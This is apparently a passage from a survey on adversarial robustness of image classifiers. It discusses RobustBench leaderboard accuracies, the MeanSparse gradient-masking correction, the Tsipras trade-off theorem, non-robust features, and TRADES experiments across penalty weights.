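### The most robust models are not the least accurate

On all four leaderboard tracks, the ten most robust models have a higher mean clean accuracy than the track as a whole, as the table shows. The three hybrid models showed the opposite pattern, with clean accuracy falling as robustness rose.

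| Track | Ten most robust | Whole track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 93.65% | 87.49% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 93.80% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 74.87% | 66.61% |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 77.94% | 73.12% |

Systems that combine two classifiers account for some of this. The other top models still average 93.3% on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and 71.5% on CIFAR-100, well above the mean for each track.

The same pattern holds at the bottom of the leaderboard. On three of the four tracks in Croce and colleagues' tables, the robust model with the lowest clean accuracy is also the least robust. On ImageNet, for example, it is a small ResNet-18 with 52.92% clean accuracy and 25.32% robust accuracy.

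The fourth track, CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, includes a five-layer network trained so that a program can prove many of its answers safe from attack. Its clean accuracy is 44.73% and its robust accuracy is 32.64%, both within half a point of the scores that put IGEBM first among the hybrid models. In a copy of the whole leaderboard that Carlini posted in 2024, the network ranks 88th of 95 on robust accuracy, and all 87 models above it also have higher clean accuracy.

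Four defences near the bottom of Carlini's copy break the pattern, with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies below 1.5%.

### How both accuracies can rise while each model pays a cost

The two results are compatible because one compares robust models with each other, while the other compares each robust model with its ordinary counterpart. Two network designs on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ show the difference.

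| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary version | Clean accuracy, robust version | Robust accuracy, robust version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 93.02% | 84.59% | 55.54% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.00% | 92.44% | 67.31% |

The robust WideResNet is more accurate than the robust ResNet, by 7.9 points on clean images and 11.8 under attack. But each robust network is less accurate than the ordinary version of the same design, by 8.4 points for the ResNet and 3.6 for the WideResNet. A leaderboard of robust models contains only the last two columns, so it doesn't show this loss of accuracy.

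The WideResNet is larger than the ResNet, and it was also trained on 20 million synthetic images instead of 10 million. More data can raise both clean and robust accuracy without a change in design. Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

When size and data are held fixed, something like the IGEBM ordering reappears. Carlini's copy includes seven WideResNet-34-10 networks from 2018 and 2019 that used no extra data. The most robust of them, trained with TRADES, has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and the lowest clean accuracy, 84.92%. The least robust has a robust accuracy of 34.22% and the highest clean accuracy, 91.51%. The other five lie between these two on both measures, in no clear order. These results suggest that the rising pattern across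 the whole leaderboard comes largely from size and data, although seven networks from different teams are not a controlled experiment. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend within groups disappears or changes direction once the groups are pooled.

Trends over time have the same problem. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for 2019 to 77.35% for 2024. But the 2019 figure comes from a single ResNet-50, while five of the six models from 2024 use the newer Swin or ConvNeXt designs, which are also more accurate after ordinary training. Some of the increase may well be because robust training now sacrifices less accuracy, but these averages can't show how much.

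The leaderboard's ranking is therefore no better evidence about a trade-off than IGEBM's place among the hybrids, because differences in model size and training data can hide a loss of accuracy that affects every model.

### MeanSparse and its leaderboard records

Bunzel ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and versions of one method, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), come first on all four tracks. MeanSparse adds an operation to a network after adversarial training, just before its activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). When an internal feature's value is close to its average, the operation replaces it with the average. The idea is that these small deviations matter little for classifying ordinary images but help an attacker.

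Adding the operation to the best CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.60%. But the operation replaces a range of values with a constant, so it can cause gradient masking. An attacker can get around the masking by using a smooth approximation of the operation when computing gradients. RobustBench reports a robust accuracy of 73.10% under such an attack, slightly below that of the original model.

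The other tracks look similar. "Best known" here means the lowest robust accuracy that any attack on record has achieved.

| Track | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known | Original model, best known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |

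The gain disappears on every track, and the modified model is about half a point less robust than the original. These numbers are upper bounds, so the deficit may not be real, but there is no longer any evidence that *MeanSparse* improves robustness.

The correction hardly affects the survey's results on clean accuracy, since the modified and original models are almost equally accurate. A stronger attack lowers the robust accuracy of one other model in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ top ten from 71.28% to 64.20%, which drops it out of the top ten. Ranking models by best known robust accuracy changes the top ten's mean clean accuracy only from 93.65% to 93.52%.

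### How far to trust the gaps

More than half of the same-architecture references are stand-ins, and the CIFAR-100 mistake shows how much a bad stand-in can distort the results. The direct matches are more reliable, but there are only nine on CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and ten on CIFAR-100.

Even a direct match compares networks that different people trained in different ways. Bunzel uses 96.00% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while the tables of Croce and colleagues list 94.78%. This 1.2-point difference is small next to the mean gap of about 8 points, but it changes the result for the closest direct match on the ℓ2 track, a robust WideResNet-28-10 with 95.16% clean accuracy. That model is 0.84 points below Bunzel's figure and 0.38 points above the one from Croce and colleagues. At the ℓ2 budget, then, the best robust networks may lose little or no accuracy compared with some ordinary versions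 of the same design.

Unequal training data probably biases the gaps in the opposite direction. The top CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model used 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data, while the ordinary same-architecture reference networks mostly learned from the standard 50,000 training images. An ordinary network trained on the same synthetic images might be more accurate than the reference, which would make the true cost higher. Finding out would require training each network with and without robust training on the same data, as Mądry's group did with theirs. Bunzel proposes, as future work, testing robust and ordinary models under one protocol and training the missing ordinary versions.

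A small gap can also mean that a defence failed. The smallest gap among the direct matches on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ is −2.18 points, and it appears to belong to a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy. That model's robust accuracy is only 1.35%, so the defence gave it almost no protection.

The survey also stops at 2024 because the leaderboard does. As of August 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to RobustBench's public code as 31 March 2025, and in July 2026 Bunzel still found no model on the leaderboard from after 2024.

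## Constructed data on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust

The robust networks on the leaderboard are mostly less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, but a better training method might close the gap. Comparing existing models can't rule this out, and a proof can do so only for specially designed data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs such data and proves that no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on it.

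### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Each "image" is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean as each of them, 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses its sign has a clean accuracy of about 99.9%.

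Now suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from every weak feature changes the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. Each change is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, but all 10,000 changes shift the average in the same direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that an ℓ∞ attacker can move a weighted sum by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that sum is 1, so the average can move by 0.06, which is six of its standard deviations.

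The first feature is much harder to attack. A change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into a negative number, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Bayes-optimal | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the label that is more probable given the features, so no classifier has a higher clean accuracy. On this data it relies almost entirely on the weak features, and the first feature affects its choice only when the average of the weak features is within about 0.005 of zero.

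### An exchange rate of 19 to 1

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers everything between these extremes. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature achieves.

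The proof considers an attacker who always subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. After this attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have under the wrong label, −y.

The classifier's accuracy and robustness depend on how it handles conflicts, where the first feature points to one label and the weak features to the other. Conflicts make up 5% of clean examples, and in these the weak features are right. They make up 95% of attacked examples, and in these the first feature is right. Because the inputs look the same in both cases, the classifier can't follow the weak features on clean data and the first feature on attacked data.

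Let B be the probability that the classifier goes against the weak features in a conflict, and let A be the probability that it goes against them when the first feature agrees with them. Then

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

accuracy under attack = (1 − p)A + pB

The second line holds because the attacked weak features always point to the wrong label, so the classifier is right exactly when it disagrees with them. Multiplying the clean error by p / (1 − p) gives p²A / (1 − p) + pB. Since p is at least one half, p² / (1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least the accuracy under attack. Therefore, if the clean error is at most δ, the accuracy under attack is at most δp / (1 − p), and a stronger attack could only lower it further.

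A simple mixed strategy shows where the two worked values come from. Suppose a classifier follows the first feature in a random 20% of conflicts and the weak features in the rest. It gives up 20% of the 5% of clean cases that are conflicts, or 1 point of clean accuracy, and gains 20% of the 95% of attacked cases, or 19 points of robust accuracy. Following the first feature in 80% of conflicts costs 4 points and gains 76. (This ignores the rare cases where the average has the wrong sign by chance.)

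The proof holds for any model size, training method or number of training examples, so a larger network or an infinite training set would not remove the trade-off on this data.

### Alternating intervals

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler example to motivate their TRADES method. Each input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the labels alternate between negative and positive in intervals of width ε. With ε = 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on through ten intervals.

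The Bayes-optimal classifier follows this pattern and has 0% clean error. But an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move any input into a neighbouring interval, where the classifier gives the opposite label, so its robust error is 100%. For instance, the attacker can move 0.25, whose label is negative, to 0.35, which the classifier labels positive. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% error with or without an attack.

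No classifier can have a robust error below 50% on this data. Each number x in a negative interval has a counterpart, x + ε, in the positive interval after it. To be robust at both, a classifier would have to answer "negative" everywhere within ε of x and "positive" everywhere within ε of x + ε. These ranges overlap, so it can succeed on at most one number in each pair.

On this data, the most robust classifier is no better than guessing. The constant "cat" classifier described earlier had a perfect retained share but only 10% robust accuracy. Here, a constant classifier has both a perfect retained share and the highest possible robust accuracy.

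### The budget has to match the data

Both examples depend on a budget chosen to suit the data. If the attacker of the weak features has a budget of only 0.01, the averaging classifier has 97.7% robust accuracy. It is then more accurate than the first-feature classifier with and without an attack, so there is no reason to give up its clean accuracy. In the interval example, if the intervals stay 0.1 wide and the budget falls to 0.01, an attacker can change the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer only near the nine inner borders. The classifier's robust accuracy rises from 0% to 82%, and its clean accuracy stays at 100%.

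The trade-off also depends on the norm used to limit the attacker. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the average of 10,000 features by only 0.005, so the averaging classifier is still 99.4% accurate. Reversing the typical average would take an ℓ2 change of 3, while reversing the first feature takes a change of 1. Against this attacker, the weak features are collectively more robust than the first feature, and the trade-off disappears.

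The choice of p also determines the size of the loss. A classifier that uses only the first feature loses at most 1 − p of clean accuracy, which is 5 percentage points here, where p is 0.95. Tsipras and colleagues call that value fairly arbitrary and note that some trade-off remains for any p below 1. With p = 0.999, however, full robustness would reduce clean accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The theorem shows that a loss can be unavoidable, but it gives no estimate of the loss for photographs.

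A trade-off can occur even when classes don't overlap, meaning that no input can have either label, as with the alternating intervals. Overlap isn't enough to cause a trade-off either, as *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) showed with points in two squares on either side of a gap. In one square 70% of the points are positive, and in the other 70% are negative, so no classifier can have a clean error below 30%. When linear classifiers were trained adversarially on 100,000 such points, clean error stayed at 30% for every budget up to half the width of the gap and could rise only for larger budgets.

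Their theorems explain this result. If the Bayes-optimal label never changes within ε of any data point, the classifier that minimises clean and adversarial error together is also Bayes-optimal, so robustness requires no loss of clean accuracy. If this condition fails, as it does in both constructed examples, putting enough weight on robustness will reduce clean accuracy. Suggala and colleagues didn't know whether photographs meet the condition at the usual values of ε, and later measurements of the distance between image classes became a major objection to applying these examples to real images.

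### Whether the label should change with the image

Robust accuracy, as defined so far, compares the classifier's answer after the attack with the original label. This is a strange standard in the interval example. When an attacker moves 0.25 to 0.35, the correct label changes to positive, but the standard counts the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer of "positive" as an error.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes three standards for judging a classifier's answer after an attack, and warns that confusing them produces claims that only seem to contradict each other. The first standard compares that answer with the original label, the second with the classifier's answer before the attack, and the third with the true label at the input's new position. In the interval example with a worst-case attacker,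 the three standards give very different scores.

| Classifier | Original label | Own earlier answer | True label at the new position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes-optimal | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Under the last standard, the ranking reverses and the trade-off disappears. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) uses that standard by default and points out that a classifier that is correct everywhere then has no adversarial error. Suggala and colleagues reach a similar result by counting a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a human observer, would give the image the same label before and after it. If the reference classifier is Bayes-optimal, there is no trade-off at any perturbation budget.

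The same criticism applies to the weak features, although less obviously. An attacked example with label +1 typically has a first feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. In clean data, the odds are more than three million to one that an example with these features has the label −1. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore answers −1, which is the right answer for the point's new position.

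For photographs, though, the original label should stay, because faint noise doesn't turn a panda into a gibbon. The theorem is therefore relevant to photographs only if people judge by something like the first feature and the weak features carry information about the label that people miss. Suggala and colleagues allow for this case, in which the reference classifier isn't Bayes-optimal. Agreeing with it and being accurate are then separate goals, and a trade-off returns.

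This trade-off seems unlikely to reduce accuracy much on photographs that people labeled. If people can name the object in nearly every picture, what they see must determine the label nearly every time, so p is close to 1. Tsipras and colleagues give two replies. On some benchmarks networks are more accurate than people, perhaps because they use fragile patterns that people ignore. And even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks might still get much of their accuracy from those patterns, and would lose it when robust training stops them from using those patterns. The second reply seems to me a more plausible explanation of the losses on CIFAR-10, but it depends on a limitation of current networks that the theorem doesn't assume.

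### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real photographs contain fragile patterns of this kind. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two labels, y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

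It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, meaning that it correlates with the label, but an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the first feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and an attacker with a budget of 0.06 reduces it only to 0.84. The average of the weak features, after rescaling, has a correlation of 0.95, which the same attacker changes to −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor the first feature.

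This would explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, since the network has to stop using features that help on clean images. It would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because two networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar non-robust features.

### Evidence from real images

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets. The most striking one contains images that seem to have the wrong labels.

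1. They took a training image, say of a cat, and chose a target class, say "dog".
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network label the image "dog". To a person it still showed a cat.
3. They stored the image with the label "dog" and repeated this for the whole training set.
4. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

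The table gives the new networks' clean accuracy. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every cat in the training set is labelled "dog", a network that learns from what people can see will call real cats dogs, and its accuracy on correctly labelled photographs should be close to zero. The accuracy was 43.7%, which means that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real dogs. With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from traces of robust features in the perturbations, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind.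 With fixed targets, robust features are a less likely explanation because they mostly indicate the wrong class.

Another training set was meant to contain only robust features. To make each image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's internal features for it matched those for a training photograph. They then gave the new image that photograph's label. A network trained on these images without adversarial examples had good clean accuracy and some robustness. When the researchers repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinarily trained network, the network trained on the resulting images had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

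Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in handwritten digits, using linear classifiers that separate fives from sevens by weighting individual pixels. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, much as in the constructed example.

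Experiments on CIFAR-10 also measured the loss of accuracy, using the same network design throughout. Some networks were trained only on adversarial images, and others on an equal mix of adversarial and clean images. Each robust accuracy below was measured under an attack with the same ℓ∞ budget as in training.

| Budget | Clean, adversarial only | Robust, adversarial only | Clean, half and half | Robust, half and half |
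| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

Ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy, so the loss in clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget, from 2.6 points to 12.6. That fits the theory, but the ratio at which robust and clean accuracy trade off is far from 19 to 1. At a budget of 8/255, adding clean images to the training raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 29.45% to 95.05% with no loss of clean accuracy.

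Non-robust features probably don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Since these bugs don't help the network classify images correctly, removing them needn't lower its accuracy.

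*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small visible parts of objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, they would be closely tied to robust features, unlike the independent weak features in the constructed data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, they should also let a network learn good general representations of images.

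The experiments are strong evidence that ordinary networks use fragile patterns and that these patterns help them label photographs. But the trade-off is unavoidable only if robust features can't provide the same accuracy. That is true of the constructed data by design, because the robust feature is wrong 5% of the time, but nobody has shown it for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar constructed dataset where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

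### A bound on how far the boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They showed that, for suitable data, among two-label classifiers with no restriction on the shape of the decision boundary, the one with the lowest robust error has a boundary close to the Bayes-optimal one.

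They measure closeness by Hausdorff distance. Take the region that each classifier labels positive, find the point in either region that is furthest from the other region, and measure how far away it is. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most

- C₀√ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary may have corners
- C₁ε if that boundary is smooth

where C₀ and C₁ depend on the data but not on ε.

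Corners matter because cutting them back shortens the boundary, and an attacker can exploit every stretch of boundary. Cutting a corner back by a distance r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces robust error by an amount proportional to εr. It also mislabels an area of about r², but the two labels are almost equally likely so close to the boundary, so this adds only about r³ to the error. The two effects balance when r is about √ε.

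Morris and colleagues contrast their bound with earlier results for simple classifiers, and describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. But the proof of that theorem covers every classifier, so a richer choice of classifiers can't reconcile the two results.

Part of the answer is that moving a classifier's boundary a short distance can change its error a lot. In the example with 10,000 weak features, changing every weak feature by about 0.03 takes a typical point across the averaging classifier's boundary. Moving the boundary by half the attacker's budget could therefore change the predicted label for a large share of the data, and a bound of order ε on the distance doesn't prevent this.

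Morris and colleagues fix the data and then shrink the budget ε. On the weak-feature data, reducing ε from 0.06 to 0.003 gives the averaging classifier 99.7% robust accuracy, so the conflict fades, as their bound suggests. The theorem instead ties the budget to the data by requiring ε ≥ 2η. Adding more weak features allows η and ε to shrink together, but each addition creates a new dataset with its own constants.

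Their bound also requires data with continuous probability densities, which rules out a first feature that is always exactly +1 or −1. Adding a little random noise to that feature would fix this without affecting the proof of the trade-off. The alternating intervals fail the requirement too, because the label switches abruptly at each border.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives further reason to think that some of the loss of accuracy is avoidable. In many of its examples, the most robust classifier's boundary lies near the Bayes-optimal one. In some examples, several classifiers tie for the lowest robust error but differ in clean accuracy, so choosing the most accurate of them would reduce the loss.

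These results do not yet give a useful guarantee for photographs. An earlier bound had ε raised to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is now the number of input values, so it restricts almost nothing for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. The new bound removes d from the exponent, but C₁ still grows in proportion to d. At a budget of 8/255, d times ε is about 96, while the ℓ∞ distance between two images can never exceed 1. The rest of C₁ would therefore have to be below about 0.01 for the bound to restrict anything. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it needs grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that expression is a number with about 6,900 digits at the usual budget.

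## TRADES: a penalty whose weight exchanges accuracy for robustness

We can't tell from the theorems how much accuracy a network loses on photographs, and leaderboard models differ too much for a comparison to show it. TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, allows a cleaner experiment. Its loss function has one term for clean accuracy and one for robustness, and β sets the weight of the robustness term. Researchers can change β alone while keeping the network, data and attack fixed.

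### From the errors to a loss

TRADES starts from the identity that robust error is clean error plus boundary error. Both are counts of images, and a slight change to a network's weights usually leaves a count unchanged, so its gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with losses that have useful gradients.

With two labels, +1 and −1, the network predicts +1 when its score f(x) is positive. Boundary error counts the correctly labeled images whose predicted label can be changed by some perturbation δ within the budget. The derivation first drops the requirement that the image be correctly labeled, which can only increase the count and removes the true label from the term. The predicted label changes when f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs, so that their product a is negative. The last step replaces the count with a loss φ(a),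 such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − a), which is at least 1 whenever a is negative and so never falls below the count.

With the hinge loss, the result for any β > 0 is

robust error − R\* ≤ (clean loss − lowest possible clean loss) + E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ(β · f(x) · f(x + δ)) ]

where R\* is the lowest clean error that any classifier can have. Zhang and colleagues also proved that for some data the two sides are almost equal, so no smaller bound of this kind holds in general. On real data it can be looser. For a network that separates handwritten ones from threes, they found a difference between the two sides of 0.006 to 0.007 and called it very small. But the robust error itself was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

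For more than two labels, f(x) becomes a list of probabilities and the loss for one image is

cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

D measures how much the outputs for the clean and perturbed images differ. Zhang and colleagues write it as a cross-entropy between the two outputs. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the outputs are identical. The theorem doesn't cover this version, since it applies only to two labels and has β inside φ.

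The choice of β can change which of two networks has the lower loss. Suppose one network gives a photograph of a cat a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and the worst perturbation changes this to 60% and 40%. Its cross-entropy is 0.11 and its KL divergence is 0.23. A less confident network gives "cat" 55% on the clean image and 51% on the perturbed one, so its cross-entropy is 0.60 and its divergence is only 0.003. The first network has the lower loss when β is below about 2.2, and the second has the lower loss when β is above that. Their losses are 0.33 and 0.60 at β = 1, and 1.46 and 0.62 at β = 6.

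### One training step

For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the algorithm does the following.

1. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every colour value.
2. It takes ten PGD steps that increase the disagreement D. Each step moves every value by 0.007, and the total change stays within a budget of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255.
3. It computes the cross-entropy on the clean images and the disagreement between each clean image and its perturbed copy.
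4. It updates the weights to lower the first quantity plus β times the second.

The first step adds noise because PGD would never move if it started from the image itself. When δ is zero, the two outputs are the same, so their disagreement is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The noise is tiny, about a quarter of one of the 256 colour levels, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so any nonzero gradient is enough for a full step.

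### Why consistent mistakes are cheap

Adversarial training compares the output for the perturbed image with the true label. TRADES applies cross-entropy with the label only to the clean image, and adds a penalty that pushes the perturbed output towards the clean output, even if the clean output is wrong. If a network labels a cat "dog", adversarial training pushes the output for the perturbed copy towards "cat", while the TRADES penalty pushes it towards "dog". Only the cross-entropy term pulls the clean output back towards "cat".

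The penalty is zero for a network that gives the same output for every image, like the constant "cat" classifier with its perfect retained share. Zhang and colleagues note that, on the data with alternating intervals, minimising the two-label loss gives a classifier closer to the constant one as β grows and closer to the Bayes-optimal one as β shrinks. The penalty does not depend on labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

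### The sweep from β = 0.1 to β = 5

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested each version using PGD-20. They did the same for a small network on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 and 40 attack steps. The table shows eight of the ten values.

| β | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Clean, MNIST | Robust, MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
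| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, each increase in β, the weight of the TRADES penalty, lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. Only β differed between these models, whereas the models in the comparison of IGEBM with other hybrids differed in other ways too.

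As β increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Going from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4, barely more than the uncertainty of 0.33 points that Zhang and colleagues report for robust accuracy at β = 5.

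Over the whole range of penalty weights, boundary error fell from 64.8% to 31.1% while clean error rose from 8.7% to 18.3%. The penalty therefore had the effect it was derived to produce, though the rise in clean error offset about two-sevenths of the reduction in boundary error.

On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points in total, while robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off is small because the digits are easier to classify.

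### A larger network and some older penalties

The main CIFAR-10 results come from a WideResNet-34-10, which has 95.29% clean accuracy after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues also trained this network with three older penalties. The table also includes the adversarially trained model from Mądry's group. All robust accuracies are measured against PGD-20.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
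| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 95.34% | 0% |
| Stability training | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Penalty on errors under attack | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The first two penalties kept clean accuracy near 95% because they hardly changed how the network responds to an attack. Like TRADES, stability training, from 2016, penalises disagreement between the outputs for an image and an altered copy, but it alters the copy with random noise instead of a worst-case perturbation. Random changes mostly cancel out. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, moving each feature up or down by 0.06 at random typically shifts their average by 0.0006, a hundredth of the shift an attacker can cause. The gradient penalty, from 2017, makes the loss flatter at the image but does not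 directly limit how steep it is a few colour levels away.

Zhang and colleagues give only one result for each older penalty, so a heavier weight might have increased robustness somewhat and reduced accuracy somewhat. The third penalty measures the error on perturbed images against their true labels. It originally used single-step FGSM, which gave no protection against PGD, so Zhang and colleagues used a multi-step attack instead. The penalty then behaved much like adversarial training, with a similar loss of clean accuracy.

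TRADES with β = 1 is 1.3 points more accurate than the adversarially trained model on clean images and 2.1 points more accurate under attack. Mądry's group could therefore have avoided at least some of its loss of accuracy. Raising β to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 7.5 points.

These results mostly held under stronger attacks. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy at β = 6 only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Croce and Hein ran individual attacks of other kinds, which lowered it more, to between 53% and 54%.

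### Repeating the sweep with AutoAttack

In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 with three values of β and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 and AutoAttack. They also tested adversarial training and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a 2020 method that trains against small worst-case changes to the network's weights as well as the images.

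| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |
| Adversarial training | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |

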